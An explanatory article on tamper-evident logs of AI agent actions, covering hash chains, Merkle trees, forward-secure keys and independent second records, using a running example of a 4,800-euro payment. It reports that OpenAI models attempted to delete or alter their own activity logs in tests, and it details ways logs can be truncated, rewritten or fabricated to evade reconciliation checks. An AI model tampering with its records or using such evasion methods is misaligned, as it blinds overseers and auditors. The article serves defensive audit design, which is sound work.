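# Tamper-Evident Logs of AI System Actions: Independent Copies, Comparison and the Limits of Agreement

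## What a tamper-evident record is, and who might alter an AI system's log

A tamper-evident record is one where a check will reveal any later change. Computer scientists first developed methods for making such records to date digital documents, and later to publish the certificates that identify websites. Researchers now apply these methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database, a mail server or a payment service. An agent's log is a list of entries, each recording one event, and is often the only account of what the agent did. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, normally keeps the log. So when a customer, an auditor or a court asks about a disputed action, the evidence comes from a party that may have a reason to alter it.

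### What the log contains and who relies on it

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe an activity log as a record of everything that goes into and comes out of an agent. The inputs include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's prompts, and outside material such as a web page the agent opened. The outputs are the model's answers, its written reasoning and its tool calls. The software around the model adds tool results and any errors, and timestamps and identifiers tie each entry to a session. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, also include human approvals and the tasks that one agent hands to another.

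*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that auditors, incident investigators and researchers all use such logs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. The public advisories described the flaw, but according to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator who wanted to know why the assistant followed those instructions would need its log of the email it received, the prompts in between, and its output.

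Opponents in a dispute also read logs, and they trust them less. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a case in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another organisation's agent, harm follows, and the two organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised the action. Regulators read logs too, since some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require certain systems to record events automatically.

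### A payment of 4,800 euros

Take a company whose purchasing agent buys machine parts. One order leaves eight entries in the log.

| Entry | Kind of event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | An employee asks for replacement parts |
| 2 | Tool call | The agent searches the suppliers' catalogues |
| 3 | Model output | The agent proposes a supplier |
| 4 | Approval | A manager approves the purchase, up to 5,000 euros |
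| 5 | Payment | The agent pays the supplier 4,800 euros |
| 6 | Error | The supplier's order system does not respond |
| 7 | Tool call | The agent submits the order again and receives a confirmation |
| 8 | Model output | The agent tells the employee the delivery date |

Weeks later someone changes the amount in entry 5 to 480. The other seven entries are consistent with either amount, because the manager approved anything up to 5,000 euros and no other entry includes a price. The operator holds the log, and each of seven outside parties is either a custodian, which holds a full copy, or a witness, which holds only short fingerprints of the log.

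Anyone who has only the operator's version of a log must judge it by reading, and readers are bad at spotting alterations. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, took 115 records of coding agents at work, changed each in one place, and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies. Another flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched originals, so its flags would be of little use to an auditor. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, caught 37%. The researchers had refined their changes until a strong model could not tell the altered copy from the original when shown both. Clumsier edits would probably be easier to spot, but a change as small as a deleted zero need not be clumsy.

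### Hashes, signatures and the word "tamper-proof"

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from data. SHA-256, a common formula, returns 64 characters whether the input is one log entry or a million. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing 4,800 to 480 in an entry gives a hash that looks completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find another input that gives the original hash. If a hash that a witness stored in March matches the one an auditor computes today, the auditor has good evidence that the entry is the same, byte for byte. The match does not prove who wrote the entry or whether it is true, as Brömme (2026) states in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*.

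Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who changes entry 5 can immediately compute a new hash for it. If the hash is stored next to the log, where the same person can overwrite both, it protects against little besides accidental changes.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer computes it from the data with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An outsider who changes entry 5 cannot produce the operator's signature on the new version, but the operator can. If the operator signs the entry with 4,800 and later signs another with 480, both signatures verify, and only somebody who kept the earlier version can show that there were two. Chains and trees of hashes let one fingerprint represent the whole log, but someone other than the operator must still keep the earlier log or its fingerprint.

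These tools are tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because they make tampering detectable but not impossible. Official documents sometimes use the stronger word. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how agents can log actions in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Operators also commonly claim that their logs are complete and tamper-proof, but Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, say that no evidence could establish the tamper-proof part. An auditor can detect a change after the fact by checking the log against keys and a signed summary that another party holds.

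Someone with the right access can therefore still overwrite entry 5 on the operator's disk. The seven outside parties affect whether anyone finds out and what anyone can do about it. A witness's fingerprint shows that the log changed, while a custodian's full copy also shows that the entry used to read 4,800.

Besides editing entries, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider other kinds of tampering: deleting entries, reordering them (so that a late approval appears to precede the payment) and showing different people different versions of the log, which is known as a split view. Each version can look unaltered, so an auditor who sees 480 and a bank that sees 4,800 will notice nothing until they compare versions.

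### Integrity, completeness, accuracy and availability

People often confuse four properties of a record that can fail separately. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the operator sealed them. Completeness means that the log contains every event it should. Accuracy means that the entries describe what happened, and availability means that the people entitled to read the log can still obtain it.

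A change that breaks a record's integrity usually makes the record inaccurate too, as the change from 4,800 to 480 does. But a correction can also break integrity. Suppose the payment software had written 480 by mistake and a clerk overwrote it with the correct figure, 4,800. The entry would now be accurate, but its integrity would be lost, because a check will show that the entry was changed but not that the change was honest. The clerk should have added the correction as a ninth entry instead.

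SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, produced incomplete records without anyone tampering with them. It accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, the program rejected the reply, prompted it for a single call, and saved a record that omitted both the reply and the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Such a record contains nothing false, and a seal on it would verify.

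The same researchers deliberately produced an inaccurate record. They gave another coding program, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it insert a sentence that the model had never written. The chain correctly verified in all 14 runs, because the false sentence had not changed after the program wrote it. Comparing custodians' copies would not reveal this kind of error either. If entry 5 had read 480 from the start, every custodian would hold an identical copy of the false entry.

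Zhao and colleagues illustrate availability with a hypothetical firm that must show that a person approved each email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm. For one email, a storage migration destroyed the hour of the log that would contain the approval. Nobody had falsified anything. The auditor must call the question undecidable and may not report a violation, because the approval may have been given and its record lost. Routine deletion can have the same effect. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. Keeping full copies of the log helps because only one has to survive.

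### Who could change the log, and what each can reach

The operator can reach everything on its own systems, including the entries, the backups, the signing keys and the program that writes the entries. It can change entry 5, recompute every hash and sign the result, perhaps to keep an embarrassing payment out of an audit. As Brömme observes, outsiders still have to trust the operator if it runs the log's software, even if the log is append-only, meaning that the software accepts new entries but no edits.

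Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but it was under the same software's control, and the other 13 had not even that. Language models made these assessments, though a model from a second vendor agreed with 15 of the 16.

An insider, meaning an employee or contractor, can access whatever their account allows. A database administrator could rewrite entry 5 and possibly the backups without having access to the signing key. In one American criminal case, court documents summarised by the US Justice Department allege that a contractor deleted about 96 databases of government information and, about a minute after deleting one of them, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being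 fired* that his employer had just fired him and his brother over a video call, and had locked the brother out but forgotten to do the same to him. A jury has since convicted the brother, and the contractor signed a plea deal that he is now trying to withdraw.

That employer hosts data for federal clients, so for those clients the deletions came from inside their hosting company. A host controls disks and backups, so it can delete a log, withhold it, or replace today's version with last month's, and the signatures on the old version will still verify. It cannot sign a changed entry unless the operator keeps the signing key on the host's machines, in which case the host can do nearly everything the operator can.

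An intruder gains the access of whatever account or machine they take over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who compromises an agent and then erases the evidence. The design of some agents makes this easier. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four agent programs in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and found that, in all four, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. A log stored as an ordinary file on the same machine has little protection from someone who takes control of that code.

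Timing limits what an intruder can hide. Suppose the operator sends a fingerprint of the log to the witnesses at six every evening, the agent makes its payment at eleven in the morning, and the intruder gets in at noon. Until six, the intruder can change entry 5 without contradicting anything the witnesses hold. A change made after six will show. Sending fingerprints more often shortens this window but doesn't close it. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer no guarantee for entries written after the break-in, because the intruder may control what the software writes.

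The AI system itself might alter its log if it has permission to write to the log or to the disk that holds it. In August 2026 OpenAI, and separately the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reported that OpenAI's models had tried to delete or alter records of their actions, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI said its models' attempts to tamper with their own activity logs during internal tests had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. An agent may also delete a log unintentionally, for example when it is told to free up disk space. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

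Each of the seven outside parties can also alter what it holds, but nothing else. If the operator's entry 5 reads 480 and one custodian's copy reads 4,800, at least one of the two differs from the original, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

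## What to record, and who should write it

Custodians hold copies of what the agent's software first wrote, so their copies include any false entries and lack any payment the software did not record. Sealing and comparing cannot correct either fault. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand what each entry contains, when the software writes it, and who else keeps a record of the same events.

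### What an entry has to contain

Nian and colleagues would record every action that a policy might apply to, down to file operations and database queries. An entry that lacks detail can be of little use. In one of their examples, a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor can't tell what the call did.

They also prove a small result about missing fields. If a field needed to check a rule is missing from every entry that bears on the rule, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many other entries the log contains. Suppose the company's rule is that the agent may pay no more than the manager approved. Entry 4 includes the limit of 5,000 euros and entry 5 the payment of 4,800, so an auditor can check the rule. If entry 4 read only "approved", the auditor could not. The company would probably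 discover this during a dispute, too late to add the field.

Failed attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and obtains a person's approval for the second version. If the log omits the first attempt, nobody can later tell whether the second version was an ordinary email or a way around the check. The purchasing agent's log has a similar gap. Entry 6 records that the supplier's order system did not respond, and entry 7 records that the agent submitted the order again, but no entry gives the contents of the first submission. If the agent changed the quantity before resubmitting, the log would not show it.

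### Two histories that leave the same log

Better fields in log entries do not help when an event has no entry. Suppose the company states that a manager approved every payment its agent made in March, and its log contains three payments for the month, each with an approval. The statement is true if those were the agent's only payments. But if the agent also made a fourth payment that nobody approved, and its software wrote no entry for it, the statement is false and the log is still identical.

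Zhao and colleagues base a proof on pairs of histories like this one. They first require the statement to specify its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes them, and a decision rule. The rule returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the statement is true and "contradicted" only when the statement is false.

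Their model makes several assumptions about who writes what:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave an action out, but it never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer is outside that party's control and accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
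- When an independent writer records an approval under a signed-in account, the approval really came from the account's holder.

The central lemma holds because a rule can use only the records it reads. If the records are the same in the two histories, the rule must give both the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

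Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this and prove that a sound rule can never return "supported" unless all three hold. One is coverage, which means the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. Suppose any history could gain a violating action without changing the independent records. Then a history in which the statement is true could gain one, and the audited party could omit it. The statement would now be false but the independent records would be the same, so the lemma applies.

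Another condition is that someone other than the audited party must record each approval, including every value the policy requires. Otherwise, there is again a twin history with identical records in which nobody approved that action in those terms. In the company's log, the agent's own software wrote entry 4. The entry shows that the software recorded an approval under the manager's account, which is weaker evidence than a record from a separate approval system that includes the amount.

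The remaining condition is that the auditor test completeness separately from integrity. Suppose the system made four payments but the log has entries for only three. The operator might sign those entries, link them in a hash chain, and send a checkpoint (a signed summary of the log) to an outside witness. All of these would verify, and they would be the same as if the system had made only three payments, because they are computed from the logged entries. Full copies would not reveal the omission either, because seven custodians would hold seven identical logs with three payments in each.

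It takes much less evidence to contradict the statement that the agent made no unapproved payments than to support it. One payment is enough to contradict it if the records establish that the agent made the payment and a complete approval log contains no approval for it. To support the statement, an auditor needs independent records that would have shown any violation, and even those may not be enough. Records from an independent payment gateway are little help if the agent can pay by another route.

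### A second writer, and what a fourth payment proves

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose a second writer, a system or organisation outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. This could be the mail gateway for emails, the authorization server (the system that issues permissions) for approvals, and the bank or payment provider for payments. The auditor then compares the two records in both directions. Checking the bank statement against the log finds payments that the log omits, and checking the log against the statement finds entries with no matching payment. Financial auditors already trace third-party confirmations into a company's books for the same reason.

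Suppose the log shows three payments from an account in March and the bank shows four. The auditor can conclude that a fourth payment left the account and that the log omits it. Zhao and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails and the agent's log, signed and correctly chained, records three. Their possible explanations also apply to the missing payment. The agent may have paid by a route its software does not log, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can therefore reject the claim that the log lists every payment from the account, but cannot yet tell whether it lists every payment the agent made or whether a manager approved them all.

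The bank may also record which login started the payment. If it shows the agent's own login, the log is incomplete. The login doesn't show whether a manager approved the payment. If a separate approval system has complete records for the period and they include no approval covering the payment, they contradict the company's statement. If that system lost some of its records, the statement remains undecidable.

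If the log lists four payments and the bank lists three, the cause may also be innocent. The bank may have rejected one payment or not yet processed it. Equal counts prove little, so the auditor should also compare amounts, payees and dates. Comparing amounts would reveal, for example, a payment that the bank recorded as 4,800 but the log had recorded as 480 from the start.

Two records are much easier to match if they contain the same identifier for each action. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an internet draft that expired in November, proposes that the user, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by an identifier sent with the request. The service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports having sent.

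### Testing a sealed log against an outside one

Dai and colleagues compared the two kinds of protection. In 14 runs, they made the coding program aider insert a statement, never written by its model, that the program had re-run all the tests and they had passed. In another 14, aider left the model's first reply out of its log. Aider's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs, so it detected none of the fabrications or omissions.

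The researchers also kept a log outside aider, at two points that no such program can avoid. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and a separate recorder noted the processes aider started and the files it changed. A script then compared the two logs, counting anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in aider's log as a fabrication or a changed entry. It reported all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications.

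Dai and colleagues regard this as their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. For a harder test, they fixed the matching rules and then ran three agent programs 84 times in total with another vendor's model. They made 66 altered copies of the resulting logs, each changed in one place, and the script flagged 64 of them. Among the 84 unaltered logs, its check for fabrications flagged none and its check for omissions flagged 15. Those 15 flags were correct, because the program SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in each case.

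Choosing the rules before reading the logs mattered. In an earlier test on 115 unaltered logs, the rules chosen beforehand flagged 37. After the researchers read the logs and exempted some kinds of text that the programs themselves legitimately write, the rules flagged one. A company that reconciles its agent's log with an outside record should expect similar false alarms at first, and should be wary of exemptions written to silence a particular alarm.

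The researchers also gave a language model the matching rules and the outside log, and asked it to add false text that would escape detection. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same log worked in all 35, because the rules required only that the sentence appear in the outside log. A one-line change then allowed each piece of the outside log to match only once. This caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from another program. Payments need the same limit. If the log lists two payments of 4,800 euros to one supplier, a single line on the bank statement must not count as a match for both.

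### Where the model's assumptions fail

These experiments also bear on the assumption in Zhao and colleagues' proofs that the audited party never invents an action. Software can easily write an entry for something that did not happen. Dropping the assumption does not make the sealed log sufficient, because even more histories then fit the same records. It also makes contradictions harder to prove, because an entry in the operator's log no longer establishes that a payment took place. The auditor therefore needs an independent record of the payment as well as of the approvals.

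The assumption that an independent writer is accurate covers only how it records what it receives, which may already be false. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues altered test output so that any failure would read as a pass before the output reached the model or the agent's log. The outside log of model traffic therefore contained any false result. The separate log of processes held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, a bank can confirm that 4,800 euros went to a supplier, but if the agent attached a false invoice number, the bank will store the false number.

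The audited party must also be unable to change the second record. In the earlier runs, the agent programs inherited the login details for the outside log's database and could have added entries, though none did. For the 84 later runs, Dai and colleagues separated the database accounts and confined each program to a network whose only exit was the recording proxy. This protects the log from the agent but not from the operator, who runs the database. The researchers therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every copy matched the outside log byte for byte.

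In the email case that Zhao and colleagues describe, other teams at the same firm run the mail gateway and the authorization server. This arrangement is reasonable when the firm wants to check its agent or the team responsible for it. It is much weaker in a dispute between the firm and a customer, because one management controls all three records. For the same reason, the purchasing company's bank is a better second writer than the company's own payment gateway.

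### Choosing the second writer

Not every action involves a bank, but Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whichever service receives an agent's call sign a receipt for it. The receipt includes the time, the result, and hashes of the request and response. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Figuera surveyed other receipt schemes for agents and found that most rely on a signature from the operator's side, for example from the agent itself or from a proxy that the operator runs. Such a signature is weaker evidence because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a participant's signature on a record of its own agents' actions proves only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened.

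Figuera acknowledges three weaknesses in the proposal. An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt, a service could collude with the operator, and services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The lack of incentive matters less for payments, since banks keep statements anyway, but it is a serious obstacle for the supplier's order system, which gains nothing by signing receipts for its customers' agents.

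Where no outside service will cooperate, a separate component on the operator's side can still keep a better record than the agent's own software. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that must sign every call that uses the agent's credentials, and that writes an entry each time it signs or refuses. It also emits a signed signal at regular intervals, so there is a visible gap if an administrator switches it off. Local actions, such as editing a file, need no credential, so the component relies on the agent's software to report them and labels those entries as reported. Such labels would be useful in any log because they would let an auditor see which actions were observed independently of the agent's software.

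Numbering can reveal some omissions as well. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, places recorders on channels such as tool calls and messages between agents, and each recorder numbers its entries in sequence. If entry 12 follows entry 10, entry 11 is missing. This works only for actions that pass through a recorder. If the purchasing agent paid through a website that no recorder covers, the sequence would have no gap.

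### Before the action, after it, or in batches

Sometimes an entry is missing because the machine crashed. What a crash can destroy depends on when the software writes.

| When the software writes | What a crash can leave behind |
|---|---|
| After the action | A completed payment with no entry |
| Before the action | An entry for an intended payment, with no sign of whether it went through |
| Before and after | At worst, an intention with no result, which the software can look up at the bank |
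| In batches | No entries for anything since the last batch, including completed payments |

Recent designs log actions that affect the outside world before carrying them out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) makes this a rule for the software around a model. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from databases, which have long logged a description of each change before making it. In the LogAct system at Meta, the software stores the agent's intention, carries it out, and then stores the result. After a crash, the model reads the log and examines the outside systems to work out how far the action got, then proposes steps to finish or undo it.

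Writing both entries reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. *L3M* (2026) notes that, in its own design, an action and the record of its result are two separate operations, and a crash can always fall between them. The software then has to query the service to find out what happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends this check before any retry, to avoid repeating the action. The purchasing agent should have checked between entries 6 and 7. The supplier's system did not respond, but it may have accepted the first order, in which case the second order bought the same parts again.

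An early entry helps only if it survives the crash. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing them to disk, and a power failure in that interval destroys them. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a system cannot guarantee an audit entry will survive if it tells its caller to go ahead before the entry is in durable storage. A crash immediately afterwards can erase the entry while the action proceeds.

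Beshane measured the effect of waiting with a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2. The prototype checks a request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record is in durable storage. These are the medians on one Apple computer with four parallel workers.

| Mode | Time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
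| Record handed to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record forced to storage (data) | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Record forced to storage (full) | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for storage thus made each request about 113 times slower, but much of the 16 milliseconds was spent queueing, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. A single worker waited about 4 milliseconds per request. With eight workers, each waited about 32 milliseconds, while total throughput stayed near 243 requests per second. These figures would differ on other disks.

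Logging adds little delay for most agents. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks and records each tool call before it runs, which adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and they put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the model's computation took most of the time in a simple task, even when the log was on a remote, geographically distributed database. The delay would matter more for a service that records thousands of events a second for many agents.

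The purchasing company could reasonably wait for the log entry to reach the disk before every payment, order and approval, and let the operating system write catalogue searches to the disk later. It can also seal stored entries later in batches, because computing the hashes and signature for a batch does not hold up the agent. In Beshane's test, sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. However, the company can still drop entries from a batch until it seals the batch and gives someone else the result. Forcing an entry to one disk also does not protect it if that disk is lost.

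## Sealing a log so that later changes show

Once the entries are in storage, the company's software can seal them, which means computing hashes that will no longer match if anyone changes an entry. The hashes have to tie the entries together, in either a chain or a tree, because if each entry were hashed separately, someone could delete an entry along with its hash and leave no trace.

### The hash chain

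In a hash chain, each entry carries a hash of what came before it. The software hashes entry 1 to get link 1, stores link 1 with entry 2, hashes the two together to get link 2, and continues to the end of the log. These are the last four steps:

```
link 5 = hash(link 4, entry 5)
link 6 = hash(link 5, entry 6)
link 7 = hash(link 6, entry 7)
link 8 = hash(link 7, entry 8)
```

Link 8, the head of the chain, depends on all eight entries and on their order.

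Suppose someone changes 4,800 to 480 in entry 5 and touches nothing else. An auditor who recomputes the chain will get the stored values for links 1 to 4 but a different value for link 5. If the person also overwrites link 5 with the new value, the mismatch moves to link 6, because the software computed the stored link 6 from the old link 5. Deleting or swapping entries also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permissions and log on a separate machine, also numbers the entries so that its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one. It writes each entry's fields in a fixed format before hashing them, so that harmless reformatting doesn't look like tampering.

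### Rewriting the chain or cutting it short

Anyone who can overwrite the whole file can hide the change by recomputing the hashes for links 5 to 8, after which the altered chain verifies from start to finish. A signature on link 8 stops an intruder who lacks the signing key, but not the operator, who has the key and can sign again. Halo-record, an open-source package that writes a hash chain for AI agents, has the same limit. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an operator can delete an embarrassing day, seal the chain again and hand over a file with no visible break.

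Deleting entries from the end of the log takes even less work, because it requires no computation. If someone deletes entries 7 and 8, links 1 to 6 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' work on genome sequences, points out that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that never had the later entries. A signature on the head offers limited protection, since the operator's signature on link 6 may still exist from when the log had six entries.

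*BioFirewall*'s software can also mix a secret key into each link, so that someone with access to the storage but not the key cannot compute valid links. However, an intruder who takes over the logging machine will usually find the key there.

### Keys that the software destroys

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, dealt with this intruder by making sure that old keys are no longer on the machine to steal. At the start, the logging machine shares a secret key, key 1, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the logging software then does the following:

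1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It computes a tag from the new link and the current key. Only someone with that key can compute the tag.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the current key.

Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a later key does not reveal an earlier one. An intruder who arrives after entry 8 finds only key 9. They can change the amount in entry 5 and recompute links 5 to 8, but they cannot compute the matching tags, which need keys 5 to 8. The trusted machine still has key 1, so it can derive all the other keys and will find that the tags are wrong.

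Cryptographers call this property forward security. Bellare and Yee defined it formally in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998) and gave constructions with security proofs, including one for access logs.

The protection covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in, and it does not stop the intruder from deleting the newest entries, which often describe the break-in. If entries 7 and 8 disappear, the tags on the first six remain valid. The intruder can't add a new entry 7, because key 7 is gone, so the trusted machine will detect a problem when more entries arrive. Until then, the log looks as if nothing has happened since entry 6.

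*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes another weakness, which depends on how an auditor checks the log. Suppose an intruder arrives after entry 6 and finds key 7. The intruder changes entry 5, recomputes the links, leaves the old tags on entries 5 and 6, and writes entries 7 and 8 with valid tags. If the auditor verifies the chain and sends only the last link and tag to the trusted machine, the machine will confirm that both are correct. It will detect the change only if it checks every tag.

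Later designs repair some of these faults:

- Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, separate writing a log from verifying it by using public keys, so an auditor needs no help from a trusted machine. Ma and Tsudik note that an intruder can still cut off the end.
- Ma and Tsudik combine all the signatures into a single running signature and erase the individual ones. An intruder cannot take the last entries back out of it, so a shortened log fails the check. But a failure does not show which entry is wrong, and checking one entry means checking them all.
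- *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, a system that changes its keys regularly and encrypts the tags to prevent the same kind of deletion.

All of these designs assume that the logging machine worked correctly until the break-in, and in particular that it erased its keys. An operator that expects to need to rewrite its log later can save a copy of key 1. Destroying keys therefore protects a company's log well against an intruder, but gives the company's customers little protection against the company. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead assume that whoever keeps the log is dishonest from the beginning and must regularly prove otherwise. With a chain, those proofs would be very long.

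### A tree over the eight entries

To prove that entry 5 belongs to the chain with head link 8, the operator must supply link 4 and everything from entry 5 onwards, because an auditor can't get to link 8 without computing each link in between. In a log with millions of entries that is a lot of data, and much of it may concern other customers. A tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree after its inventor, Ralph Merkle, avoids this problem. The following example uses the version that *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines for public logs of websites' certificates.

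The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains:

```
                        root
                 /                \
            h1234                  h5678
           /     \                /     \
        h12       h34          h56       h78
       /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
      h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
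```

Here h5 is the hash of entry 5, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 together, and the root is the hash of h1234 and h5678. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, eight, to produce a checkpoint. Changing entry 5 changes h5, h56, h5678 and the root, while the other 11 hashes stay the same.

The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. When the log had six entries, its root was the hash of h1234 and h56.

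Before hashing, the software puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each log entry and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could join h5 and h6 into one string and present it as a log entry, because its hash would be h56, which is in the tree.

### Proving that entry 5 is in the log

Suppose an auditor has the checkpoint for eight entries and wants to know whether the payment of 4,800 euros is in the log. The operator sends entry 5, its position and an inclusion proof made up of the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The auditor then computes the remaining hashes needed for the check.

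| Step | The auditor hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 5 | h5 |
| 2 | h5 and h6 | h56 |
| 3 | h56 and h78 | h5678 |
| 4 | h1234 and h5678 | The root |

If the last result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 5 is in the log at that position and with that amount. The position determines which hash goes on the left at each step. The auditor has not seen the other seven entries.

If the operator sends an entry 5 that reads 480, step 1 gives a different hash, and so does every step after it. To make the false entry pass the check, the operator would have to find three other hashes that lead from it to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

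The proof doesn't need its own signature, and it doesn't expire. On the day of the payment, the supplier could ask for entry 5, the three hashes and the checkpoint, and store them in very little space. If the company later changed its log, the supplier could still show that the company had signed a checkpoint for a log that recorded the payment as 4,800 euros.

### Proving that eight entries extend six

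An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. An auditor who comes back later also needs to know whether the new version still contains the old one. Suppose the auditor stored a checkpoint when the log had six entries and has now received one for eight entries. The operator sends a consistency proof, again made up of three hashes: h56, h78 and h1234.

| Step | The auditor hashes | Result |
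|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1234 and h56 | Must equal the root for six entries |
| 2 | h56 and h78 | h5678 |
| 3 | h1234 and h5678 | Must equal the root for eight entries |

Both roots come from the same h1234 and h56, which together cover the first six entries. If both comparisons succeed, those entries are the same in the two versions, and entries 7 and 8 came after them.

If the operator changes entry 5 after giving out the first checkpoint, the new log has a different h56. Step 1 fails if the operator sends the new value, and step 3 fails if it sends the old one. The same happens if the operator replaces entry 6. If it only deletes entries, the new checkpoint gives a smaller entry count than the old one, so the auditor can see the problem without a proof.

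### Logs with millions of entries

Doubling the length of a log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. With SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes from a working log of 10,000 AI agent actions. A consistency proof can be one hash longer than the figures in the table, so a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

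Crosby and Wallach tested a tree on 80 million events. They collected four million from 13 servers in their department and replayed them 20 times. Their program sent about 3,100 bytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. Their proofs are longer than the 864 bytes in the table partly because they include extra data for searching the log.

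On one processor core of the time, the program added 1,750 events per second. Signing a new root after every event used 83% of the processor time, and without it the rate would have been 10,500. Crosby and Wallach estimated that signing once every 16 events would allow 17,000 events per second. The program produced 8,600 proofs per second for recent events still in memory, but only 32 per second for events from anywhere in the log, because it had to wait for the disk.

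The search data lets an operator prove that it has left nothing out of an answer. Suppose every hash in the company's tree also carries the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes above it cover that figure too. An auditor asks for all payments over 1,000 euros. The operator returns entry 5, along with h6, h78 and h1234, each marked with a largest payment of zero. Once the auditor recomputes the root, those zeros rule out a large payment in the other seven entries, provided that the software marked each entry correctly, so auditors have to spot-check the marks.

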